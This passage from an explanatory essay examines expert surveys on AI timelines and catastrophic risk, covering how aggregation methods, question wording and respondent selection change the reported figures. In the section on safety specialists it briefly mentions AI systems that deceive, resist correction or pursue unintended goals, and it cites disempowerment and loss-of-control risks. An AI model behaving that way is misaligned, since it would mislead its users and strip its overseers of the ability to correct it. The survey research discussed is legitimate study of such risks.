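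Most of that doubling is an effect of round numbers. The share giving at least 10% differs by only four percentage points between the two groups, but it is just under half in one and just over half in the other, which is enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. Chance alone would produce a gap of that size roughly one time in ten. But the same two questions also had medians of 5% and 10% in 2022, so there may be a small real effect. People may find a disaster more believable when someone tells them how it would happen.

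The general question has the lowest share of respondents giving at least 10%, although its figures should be the highest in the table. "Extremely bad" covers more outcomes than extinction or disempowerment, and respondents were told to assume that HLMI would exist, which removes one reason for a low answer. For this question, they had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, which perhaps reminded them how many other outcomes were possible.

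The only conclusion AI Impacts draws from the three extinction questions is that the median researcher puts the risk at 5% or more. This inference is sound, because a risk of 5% within a century is at least 5% over all time. The data do not support finer distinctions, such as a claim that researchers fear loss of control more than other AI disasters.

### Percentages and odds

*Forecasting Existential Risks*, a 2023 report by Ezra Karger and colleagues mainly about a forecasting tournament, also describes a much larger effect in a survey of members of the public, all college graduates. One group first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual format. A reduction of that size would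 turn an estimate of 5% into about 1 in 15 million.

The researchers changed both the examples and the answer format at once, so the result doesn't show which one mattered. Readers debated this in the comments on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), the post in which the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, presented the report. One reader blamed the format, because people usually see odds used for lotteries and percentages for elections. Another suspected the examples and proposed a test in which one group would see rare events expressed as percentages and the other would see common events expressed as odds, such as a coin toss (1 in 2) or a die roll (1 in 6).

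The experiment didn't include AI researchers or superforecasters. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected tournament participants to be less susceptible, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A reader replied that a smaller effect could still be large, since lowering an expert's 5% estimate by only three orders of magnitude would give 1 in 20,000.

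In October 2025, more than two years after the report came out, AI Impacts replied that, to its knowledge, researchers had observed the effect only once. It also argues that, even if the effect were common among people with mathematical training, nobody would know whether the lower answers were more accurate. This is a fair point, because a list of lightning deaths pulls answers down just as a percentage scale may push them up.

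AI Impacts' remaining argument is weaker. It argues that people who have thought about AI risk for a long time will have come across other rare events, so their estimates should be lower if such comparisons matter. The respondents who had thought most about the subject did not give lower estimates, but many of them may have thought about it because they were already worried, and thinking about AI doesn't necessarily involve comparing it with lightning.

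The experiment is a strong reason to distrust any single figure for the general public's estimate of the chance of extinction. Whether the wording also changes AI researchers' answers is an open question, which the survey team could easily settle by giving a random group of respondents the "1 in X" version. The Forecasting Research Institute has planned work on better ways to ask about very small probabilities. A comment on those plans, *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, suggests having forecasters compare risks with one another and giving less weight to people who handle small probabilities badly.

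### From three answers to one date

No respondent in the AI Impacts survey drew the curve behind the headline date. Grace and colleagues construct it in three steps.

1. Each respondent's answers make three points on a graph of probability against time. The team fits a gamma distribution to them, which here gives a smooth curve that starts at zero and rises towards 100%. Two numbers determine its shape.
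2. For each year, the team takes the mean of the probabilities on everyone's curves. If Fᵢ(t) is respondent i's probability that the milestone will arrive by year t, the group curve is F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n.
3. The headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%.

Suppose there are only two respondents, and one's curve gives the milestone a 95% chance of arriving by 2040 while the other's gives it 5%. The mean is 50%, so 2040 becomes the group's date, even though neither respondent thinks the chance is close to 50%.

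The team averages probabilities instead of years because a few enormous answers can distort an average of years. In 2023, the mean answer for the number of years until a 50% chance of full automation was about 784,000, while the median was 70.

### What the reanalysis changed

In his reanalysis, published in December 2024, Adamczewski varied each step to see how much the result depended on it. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* recommended the reanalysis.

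The curve fitting looked like the weakest part, but changing it hardly affected the group forecast. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it generally can't pass through three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve showed 99.98%. Adamczewski judged the fit extremely poor for more than 15% of responses. He tried a different measure of error, and he also tried replacing the gamma curves with his own more flexible ones, which pass exactly through all three points. He doesn't fully understand why neither change made much difference, but most of the original fits were acceptable.

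Taking the median probability for each year instead of the mean had a larger effect. For every milestone Adamczewski examined, the median curve starts below the mean curve and later rises above it, so the group seems more certain about the timing. The year when the probability of HLMI reaches 50% stays almost the same. Adamczewski uses the median but has very low confidence that it is an improvement.

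The biggest change to the headline came from combining the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight.

| Analysis of the 2023 data | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL combined, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski's calculation for FAOL gives 2110, six years earlier than the date Grace and colleagues published. Most respondents considered full automation nearly certain by 2500, but a minority put the chance very low even then, which keeps the mean below 80% until 2843. Answers about 2080 and 2100 are similarly split, with one large group near 0% and another near 100%, so the mean falls between them and represents few respondents' views.

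He argues that the questions should be combined because people will remember one number whatever the survey team does, and they tend to choose the earlier one. He checked 20 papers that cited the 2023 results. Of the seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. The sample is small, but the pattern is clear. AI Impacts mentioned both questions in its own summary and said that the expected time to human-level performance had dropped by one to five decades, so it didn't cause this pattern.

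One objection to the 2073 estimate is that it doesn't correspond to any question in the survey. If HLMI and FAOL are different events, their average isn't the date of either. If they are the same event, respondents don't have a stable opinion about it, and averaging hides this. Adamczewski replies that the survey team already combines answers from people who named years and people who gave probabilities, even though those two groups also disagree widely. He is right that the team is inconsistent, but 2073 still depends on his decision to weight the two questions equally. Someone who thinks the HLMI respondents answered too hastily would want a later date. Reporting both 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL is more informative than reporting the average.

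His advice on presentation is easier to accept. Instead of giving only the year when the chance reaches 50%, he would give two points, such as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, and show how far the experts disagree. For 2048, the middle half of individual forecasts runs from 1% to 60%. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire graph.

### Five experts, four summaries

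Summarizing estimates of a catastrophe's probability doesn't require curve fitting, but someone still has to choose a method. Suppose five experts put the risk at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%.

- The *median* is the middle value, 5%.
- The *mean* is (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n, here 86.1% / 5, or 17.2%.
- The *geometric mean of odds* starts by turning each probability into odds, o = p / (1 − p), so that 20% becomes 0.25 and 60% becomes 1.5. The group's odds are O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), here about 0.046. Turning them back into a probability with O / (1 + O) gives about 4.4%.
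- The *share above a threshold* is the number of experts at or above it, divided by n. Two of the five say at least 10%, so the share is 40%.

A newspaper could truthfully report that experts put the risk at about 4%, at 5% or at 17%, or that four in ten think it is at least 10%. Changing one expert's answer at a time shows which changes affect each summary.

| Change | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds | Share giving at least 10% |
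|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 17.2% | 4.4% | 40% |
| Lowest answer falls from 0.1% to 0.001% | 5% | 17.2% | 1.8% | 40% |
| Middle answer rises from 5% to 10% | 10% | 18.2% | 5.0% | 60% |
| Highest answer rises from 60% to 95% | 5% | 24.2% | 7.1% | 40% |

The median does not show how extreme the highest and lowest estimates are, so it would still be 5% if the two most worried experts were certain of disaster. It is also sensitive to small changes in the middle, where one person moving from 5% to 10% would double it.

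The mean depends mostly on the high answers, and differences among the low ones barely change it. In the example, the 60% answer from one expert contributes 12 of the mean's 17.2 points. A reader who sees only the mean can't tell whether everyone is fairly worried or one person is very worried.

The geometric mean of odds is more sensitive to small probabilities than the arithmetic mean. Adamczewski gives the example of two forecasts, 1% and 10%, whose arithmetic mean is 5.5%. If the lower forecast falls to 0.1%, the arithmetic mean only drops to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds drops from 3.2% to 1.0%. The larger drop makes sense if the person who said 0.1% had good reasons to be ten times as confident, but if that person was overconfident, one careless answer can pull down the whole group's estimate.

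A single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean of odds zero, whatever the other answers are, unless someone answers 100%, which leaves it undefined. Adamczewski couldn't use it for the AI Impacts data because many respondents had given 0% or 100%. Replacing extreme answers with milder ones avoids the problem, but the result then depends heavily on the chosen limit. He found that the ordinary mean roughly matches the geometric mean of odds when every forecast below 10% counts as 10% and every forecast above 90% counts as 90%.

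Another option is to delete the zeros. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament that Karger and colleagues ran, deletes them on the ground that nobody can be infinitely confident that humanity will survive. It also supposes that the forecasters who answered zero meant an astronomically low risk. If so, deleting their answers removes the most optimistic people from the group and makes the average too high.

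The share of experts above a threshold shows how widespread a worry is, which the other summaries don't. But answers of 10% and 99% count the same if the threshold is 1%. The share also depends on which threshold the reporter chooses. In the example, 80% of the experts give a probability of at least 1%, and 20% give at least 50%.

Which number to use depends on the purpose. Someone who believes that one of the five experts is right, but has no idea which, should use the mean. The median better describes a typical expert's opinion. For a policy debate, the full list of five answers is better than any summary. If there are thousands of respondents, a chart of the distribution can replace the list.

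There is some evidence that combining forecasts improves them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that, on questions since settled, the median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasts by roughly one standard deviation. But the median was no more accurate than extending past trends, and many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

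## How the choice of respondents changes the answer

AI Impacts chooses its respondents by where they have published. Other teams have surveyed the most cited authors, the fellows of a professional society, the people at a particular meeting or the readers of a news site. Median estimates of the probability of the worst outcomes range from 2% to 25% across these surveys. Part of that range comes from the choice of respondents, but the surveys also used different questions and took place in different years. The effect of the respondents is easiest to see in surveys where several groups answered the same question at about the same time.

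### One question, several groups

Müller and Bostrom invited four groups to take a survey in 2012 and 2013. The first group had attended a conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI. Most of them did no technical work, and they were often critical of claims that AI would progress easily. The second group had attended two conferences on AGI in Oxford. The other two were members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers, and the 100 most cited living authors in AI.

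All respondents gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined here as a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They also estimated the chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI. They then divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

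| Group | Answered | 50% year for HLMI (median) | Superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI (median) | "Extremely bad" outcome (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
| Most cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 8% |

The dates for HLMI are within ten years of each other, but the groups disagree much more about what happens afterwards. Müller and Bostrom's summary puts the chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome at about one in three. The conference participants gave 35% and 36%, while the Greek researchers and the most cited authors gave 19% and 21%. The overall figure is close to the conference figures because the conferences supplied 115 of the 170 answers. If Müller and Bostrom had polled only the other two groups,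 they would have reported about one in five.

Müller and Bostrom describe the split as between "theoretical" and "technical" groups. But they also say the vast majority of the AGI attendees did technical work, so a lack of technical training can't explain that group's high estimates. The conference attendees were more likely to reply than the other groups, and they knew who was asking, because Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the events. One participant in a discussion of *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a survey by an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suspected that knowing the surveyor's identity had influenced people's answers to that survey.

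The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had given a keynote speech in Thessaloniki, refused to take part, calling the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. To check whether other non-respondents shared his doubts, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did. The two from the most cited group expected HLMI earlier than their group's median, and the one from Thessaloniki expected it later. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that sceptics had stayed away, though they admit that three people are too few for confidence. Someone as opposed to the survey as Dreyfus would probably have ignored the second request too.

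Walsh repeated the HLMI question, with the same definition, in a survey in early 2017 for *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). He suspected that the AGI attendees had made the earlier results too optimistic. His AI experts were authors from two broad AI conferences. His robotics experts were authors from a leading robotics conference and fellows of a robotics society. The non-experts were readers of The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public.

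| Group | Respondents | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 200 | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics experts | 101 | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Readers of The Conversation | 548 | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

The readers expected HLMI to arrive more than twenty years earlier than either group of experts did. They also judged more jobs likely to be automated within two decades, an average of 36.5 out of 70 occupations, against 31.1 for the AI experts and 29.0 for the robotics experts. Walsh concludes that the public expects progress to be faster than it will be.

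His data show that the groups differ, but expertise may not be the only reason. The readers found the survey through a link in an article about a program that had just beaten some of the world's top poker players. Those who responded had therefore just been reading about an AI success and were interested enough to click. A random sample of the public might have given later dates.

### Separating people from questions and dates

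Walsh's AI experts put HLMI at 2061, while Müller and Bostrom's most cited authors had put it at 2050. Both polls used the same definition, and the four years between them don't obviously explain the gap, since Walsh had thought that recent advances in machine learning might bring the date forward. However, his respondents had just considered 70 occupations, and thinking about difficult jobs first may have led them to give later dates. The same effect may explain why AI Impacts gets such late dates for full automation of labor. The most cited authors also numbered only 29, so chance could account for some of the gap.

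Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, surveyed a population that AI Impacts had already covered. In autumn 2019 they wrote to all 2,652 authors from the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences. They received 524 replies, of which 296 contained usable forecasts. They asked when machines would collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than "the median human paid to do that task". As a group, the respondents gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2060.

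These three surveys of conference authors between 2016 and 2019 produced nearly identical dates (2061, 2061 and 2060), even though their definitions differed. AI Impacts asked about every task, Walsh about most professions, and Zhang and colleagues about 90% of tasks. The strictest definition should have produced the latest date, but many respondents probably had a general idea of human-level AI in mind and paid little attention to the exact definition. For this group in those years, the type of respondent predicts the date better than the definition does. Wording can still matter a great deal, as the much later dates for full automation of labor show.

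Zhang and colleagues found the same effects of background and wording as AI Impacts did. Timelines were 49% shorter among researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia than among those who had studied in North America, and 57% shorter when respondents named years instead of probabilities. When the analysis included both background and wording, only wording had a statistically significant effect. Comparing researchers from two countries is therefore unreliable if the surveys used different forms of the question.

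The median respondent to Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey gave a 2% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome from high-level machine intelligence, compared with 5% in AI Impacts' 2016 survey of the same two conferences. The people who answered in 2019 had fewer influential publications than those who didn't, and were more likely to work at universities. This partly supports Margaret Mitchell's suspicion that surveys miss busy senior researchers, although Zhang and colleagues saw no worrying bias overall.

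Some surveys appear to disagree only because they phrase the question differently. In March 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni surveyed 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), many of them leaders in the field, and 80 answered. Like Walsh, he doubted that Müller and Bostrom's respondents were typical. According to Walsh, he asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never.

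Etzioni's headline for the result was that experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity, but he had asked only about timing, and someone can expect superintelligence in 2060 and still be afraid of it. The answers also don't contradict the earlier poll. The most cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's poll expected HLMI around 2050 and gave superintelligence an even chance of following within 30 years, so most of them would presumably have chosen "more than 25 years" as well. The 25% who answered "never" are the best evidence that the fellows were more sceptical, but even they were asked about superintelligence, which is harder to achieve than HLMI.

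*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) summarises a survey on methods, with 475 respondents, that an AAAI presidential panel reported in 2025. Of the respondents, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and 77% prioritised AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over the direct pursuit of AGI.

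Some of the 76% may still expect AGI soon, because researchers may invent other approaches. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, 52.4% of the 103 researchers thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, and according to Playtech, 66% thought it already existed or would arrive within five years. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 18% of respondents must have given both answers.

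The difference between this poll and AI Impacts' 2024 survey is hard to attribute to one cause. Besides the almost four in ten respondents who wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems, 15.7% wanted to suspend it temporarily. Together they make up 55%, compared with 34% who chose a slower pace in the AI Impacts survey. A gap of 21 percentage points is too large to put down to chance in a random sample of 103. It could reflect nearly two years of events or a different mix of respondents, 44% of whom were from Europe. The questions also differed, since AI Impacts asked which pace would make respondents most optimistic and Cybernews asked what should happen.

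### Why a main worry and a probability can seem to conflict

O'Donovan and colleagues wanted to learn what worries AI researchers without asking them for predictions. In June and July 2024 they wrote to 99,516 people who had written AI papers in an online archive, without offering payment. People started 7,595 surveys, and the team analysed 4,260. The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which includes everyone who started. The 4% that AI Impacts quotes matches the number analysed.

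O'Donovan and colleagues asked, among other questions, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted the 3,718 written answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. The largest were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came to 3.4%. They present this as a correction to a public debate that concentrates on extreme threats.

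The 3.4% is compatible with AI Impacts' finding that the median researcher gives extinction or disempowerment a 5% or 10% chance, because the two surveys used different questions. Suppose a researcher believes that AI is already filling elections with false stories, and also sees a 5% chance of extinction. She would answer "misinformation" if asked for one worry, and 5% if asked for a probability. If a thousand researchers shared her views, none would name extinction as their main worry, but their median probability of extinction would be 5%.

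Respondents to the Cybernews poll estimated the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI and also chose the greatest danger from AI over the next ten years. More than four in ten put the chance of a catastrophe this century at 10% or more, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* (2026). Only 20.4% chose AI systems that pursue unintended goals as the greatest danger, while 37.9% chose misuse by people and 28.2% chose effects on society, such as the concentration of power. The same people answered both questions in the same nine days, so the difference cannot come from who was asked or when. The answers are compatible, because people could cause a catastrophe by misusing AI, for example to make a biological weapon.

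How researchers group the answers also matters. Karanam, who did most of the sorting for O'Donovan's team, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure is incomplete. A slightly larger share, 4.0%, worried about keeping AI under control or aligned with human values. Adding the categories for disempowerment, advanced AI and unspecified safety fears brings the total to 12% at most, which is more than malicious use alone. A fair comparison would also combine the categories about how people use AI, which account for nearly 25% of answers. Existential risk is a minority concern under either grouping, though less marginal than one would think from the 3% figure alone.

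Judging by their answers to the open question, most researchers don't rank their worries by the expected number of deaths. If they did, they would probably put a 5% risk of extinction first, since 5% of the world's population is about 400 million people. Perhaps they give more weight to harms they can already see, or perhaps they don't take their own 5% very seriously. The second possibility would support Thomas Dietterich's doubt that people analyze the risk carefully before giving a number. The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues is therefore good evidence of what occupies researchers, but not of how likely they think extinction is.

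### Do safety specialists know more, or did worry bring them in?

Some of the highest estimates come from people who work on AI risk. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, surveyed attendees. Fifty-nine allowed the organisers to share their answers. The median estimate for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%.

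The question put to the 59 attendees did not mention AI, so an answer could include a nuclear war or a pandemic. It also left out AI Impacts' condition that the loss of power be as severe as extinction. One attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not be a bad outcome. Both omissions raise the estimate, while the 2100 deadline lowers it. The wording is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two groups, because the attendees' answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and even the lowest was as high as AI Impacts' median in 2023.

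The difference in timelines is harder to measure. The attendees' median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, nine years before AI Impacts' date for HLMI. But the attendees were estimating when AI could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, which resembles full automation of labor. AI Impacts' respondents put that at 2098, 65 years later than the attendees' date. Neither comparison is exact, because the last 10% of jobs may be the hardest to automate and AI had advanced in the fourteen months between the surveys.

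Very high estimates can also come from a handful of people. In November 2026 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published a survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts, which Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises. The survey defined humanity's downfall as extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future, caused by advanced AI before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the risk between 60% and 80%. Other respondents considered it low, and a third group said that nobody knows enough to estimate it. Three answers of 70% add 4.2 percentage points to the mean of a group of 50, and more if those who gave no number are left out. The three colleagues may also have discussed the question with each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three unconnected people.

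One explanation for the safety specialists' high estimates is that they know more about the risks. They study how AI systems deceive, resist correction or pursue the wrong goals, while an expert on image recognition may never have needed to. The least worried AI experts also tend to be the least familiar with basic safety concepts. If this explanation is right, the specialists' estimates deserve more weight than those of other AI experts.

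Safety researchers may also give higher estimates of risk because people who were already worried chose the field. Suppose 1,000 students know equally much about AI, and 800 of them put the risk of catastrophe at 2% while 200 put it at 25%. If 1% of the first group and 10% of the second go into safety research, the new safety researchers will be 8 people at 2% and 20 people at 25%. Their median will be 25%, and the median of the other 972 students will be 2%, even though nobody has learned anything new about the risk.

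Selection almost certainly accounts for part of the gap. People who think the risk is negligible have little reason to attend a summit about it, let alone lead an organisation devoted to it. AI Impacts also found only a small difference between researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines and those who hardly had. This is evidence against a strong effect of knowledge, but it is weak, because reading and thinking about a subject is not the same as years of research on it.

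Belief in AGI may be one reason some people go into safety research and others build more powerful systems. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 5% of researchers who thought AGI was inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of researchers who did not think it was inevitable. Those who thought it was inevitable were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

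Conference authors aren't a neutral standard either, because someone who thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone may avoid a career in building it. Even if worry did draw specialists into the field, they could be right, since some may have recognised a real danger early. But their agreement would then be weaker evidence than if they had started out undecided.

Following the same people over time would help separate the explanations. Researchers could ask graduate students for their estimates before they choose a specialty, then ask again every few years. If the future safety researchers already gave higher estimates as students, they entered the field because they were worried. If their estimates started level with their classmates' and rose later, they changed their minds because of the work, though this could reflect pressure from colleagues rather than evidence.

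A study that followed students into safety research would have to start with thousands of them, because few enter the field and many stop replying. When Zhang and colleagues wrote to the 352 people who had answered the 2016 AI Impacts survey, 84 replied, and only 49 could be matched to their earlier answers. Those 49 moved their forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people the change could be due to chance.

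Safety researchers who entered the field for reasons unrelated to worry, such as engineers whose employer transferred them, would be particularly informative. A team could also randomly assign AI researchers to study either the best arguments on both sides of the safety debate or an unrelated subject. If estimates rose among those who studied safety, familiarity would be part of the explanation. That would not show that the higher estimates were more accurate, since people can find a bad argument convincing. Testing accuracy would require specialists and other AI researchers to predict near-term outcomes that can be checked, such as whether new AI systems will deceive their users in a specified test.

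## Delphi studies: anonymous rounds of judgment and revision

In a Delphi study, experts see the group's answers and reasons and can then change their own answers, unlike people who take the AI Impacts survey, who give each estimate once and never find out why others disagreed. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the method in the 1950s for military questions on which they had little data. In June 2026, a team from the University of Queensland and MIT's FutureTech research group published a Delphi study of 24 risks from AI.

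### How the rounds work

1. *Choosing the panel.* The organisers decide what counts as expertise and recruit people who have it. No later step can correct a one-sided panel.
2. *First judgments.* Each expert fills in a questionnaire privately and usually gives reasons.
3. *Feedback.* The organisers show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, without names.
4. *Revision.* Each expert answers again and may keep or change the earlier answer.
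5. *Stopping.* The organisers repeat the feedback and revision until they meet a rule set in advance. They may fix the number of rounds, wait for a certain level of agreement, or stop when answers hardly change from one round to the next.

If organisers continue a Delphi study until the experts agree, some experts may give in because they are tired. A study that stops after a fixed number of rounds, or once answers change little between rounds, can end with the experts still disagreeing.

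Anonymity is meant to keep status from influencing answers. In a meeting, a junior researcher may hesitate to contradict a famous professor, and the professor may hesitate to change an estimate in front of colleagues. Neither has this problem when nobody knows who wrote what. Exchanging reasons can also remove disagreements that come from misreading the question.

### How agreement can be false

A panel can appear to agree more because some members have left. Suppose six experts put a risk at 5% and four put it at 40%, for a mean of 19%. If three of the four who said 40% drop out, the mean falls to 10%, although nobody has changed their mind. Organisers can check for this by comparing the first answers of people who left with those of people who stayed.

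Experts may also drift towards the median without being persuaded. Someone who learns that her estimate is far from it might move because she has read a good argument, because she assumes the majority knows better, or because she doesn't want to defend an unusual answer again. The final numbers look the same in all three cases. Anonymity hides who holds the majority view but not the view itself, so it protects better against deference to particular people than against conformity. Organisers could measure the drift by showing a random half of the panel only the numbers and the other half both the numbers and the reasons. If both halves converged equally, the arguments probably contributed little to the convergence.

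### Weighting experts by their performance

Most Delphi studies count every panelist equally. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that weights experts by how well they answer test questions. The organisers know the answers to these questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The true value should fall below the low one 5% of the time and above the high one 5% of the time.

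The organisers then calculate two scores for each expert. *Calibration* (C) measures how well the true values fit the expert's stated percentages. Out of 20 true values, about 18 should lie between the expert's low and high values, so someone who captures only 10 was far too confident. *Information* (I) measures how narrow the ranges are, because anyone can capture every true value by making the ranges very wide. Expert i's weight is wᵢ = Cᵢ × Iᵢ, or zero if calibration is below a cutoff. The group forecast is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

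This works well for volcanoes, since organizers can ask about measurements from past eruptions that the panel hasn't memorized. Superintelligence has no past cases. Organizers could ask how much AI systems will improve on a particular test by next year, but someone who predicts this accurately may have no special insight into whether people could control a superintelligence. The choice of test questions could also decide the result, because questions about computer chips would favor engineers and questions about industrial accidents would favor safety researchers. Standing panels such as LEAP collect forecasts on nearer events, which at least lets experts build a track record.

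### The MIT and Queensland study

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Panelists needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. The team invited 826 people by direct email or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others came through professional networks or volunteered through a public form. Only nine panelists reported working for a company that builds the most advanced AI systems. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but the team says the bank did not influence the data or the analysis.

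The team held three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts (79%) completed all three. The 24 categories included discrimination, fraud, environmental harm and AI systems pursuing their own goals. Experts rated only the categories they said they knew, so each category had between 34 raters (environmental harm) and 163 (lack of transparency).

For each category, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by 2030, from "negligible" to "catastrophic", under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue what they already do but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The average probability that experts assigned to catastrophic harm was above 10% for 18 of the 24 categories under business as usual, and for five under pragmatic mitigations.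 The table shows the five categories with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% confidence interval | With mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI "race") | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |
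| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | between 5% and 10% |

Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10% with mitigation. The confidence intervals overlap so much that the order of the top few categories means little. The interval for false information extends below 10%, so the count of 18 could change with a slightly different panel. Saeri and colleagues use 10% as a convenient reference level and warn that small changes to the scale could move a category across it.

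The lower figures under mitigation don't show that any particular policy works. The team deliberately kept the scenario description short, so experts may have imagined quite different policies. The same experts also rated both scenarios and knew which was supposed to be safer. One panelist noticed that their estimates differed by about five points and wondered how much of this came from a habit of choosing round numbers.

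The panel probably leans towards concern. Its members work on AI risk, some volunteered, and each rated only their own specialties. Worry may have led them into the field, as it may have led the safety specialists at the Summit on Existential Security. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their experts have no track record as forecasters and may be less well calibrated than people who have one.

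### Did the rounds change anything?

The working paper gives no figures for how far answers moved between rounds or whether the spread narrowed. This is a serious omission in a Delphi study, because readers can't tell whether the 21.5% reflects first impressions or an exchange of arguments. The paper also doesn't compare the first answers of the 58 people who didn't finish with those of the people who did. The team has released its data, so other researchers may be able to make both comparisons.

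The panelists' written comments show that some revised their judgments. After reading other experts' reasons, one changed their rating of schools and universities from "minimally" to "highly vulnerable" to risks from interacting AI systems. Another raised their severity rating for competitive dynamics. Others kept their judgments, including one who insisted that every actor was at least highly vulnerable to false information, even if this was "not consensus". The team selected these comments to illustrate the range of reasoning, so they can't establish how common either reaction was.

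Two features of the questionnaire could have affected how panelists revised their answers. The software filled in each person's previous answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged. The team also used AI language models to help summarise the experts' comments, and placed the summaries above the originals. Panelists in a hurry might have read only the summaries, so any slant in them could have reached the whole panel.

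The team counted ratings of who is vulnerable and who is responsible as a consensus if at least 90% fell within one point of the median on a five-point scale and a minimum share matched the median exactly. That minimum is more than 60% in the main text but more than 50% in the supplement. By this test, the panel often agreed that AI users and the affected public are highly or extremely vulnerable to most of the risks, and that the developers of general-purpose AI carry a high degree of responsibility for addressing them. The panel gave governments, regulators and standards bodies similarly high ratings for responsibility.

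The pass rate was 81% for vulnerability ratings with a median of 5 and 14% for those with a median of 3. The difference is partly arithmetic, because a median of 5 means that at least half the experts chose 5, whereas a median of 3 can result from equal groups choosing 1, 3 and 5.

Saeri and colleagues did not test for consensus on the chances of catastrophe, because experts had spread their points over several levels instead of choosing one. The study's most widely reported percentages are therefore averages, not a consensus, and the experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe was.

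### What counted as a catastrophe

A harm counted as catastrophic if it caused more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible damage on a similar scale, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy or a total surveillance state. Any one of these was enough, so the chance of "catastrophe" is higher than the chance of a million deaths.

The financial threshold is much easier to reach than the one for deaths. Treating $100 billion as equivalent to a million deaths values a life at $100,000. American regulators use roughly $10 million, which would make $100 billion equivalent to about 10,000 deaths. The $100 billion threshold is also less than a thousandth of the world's annual economic output.

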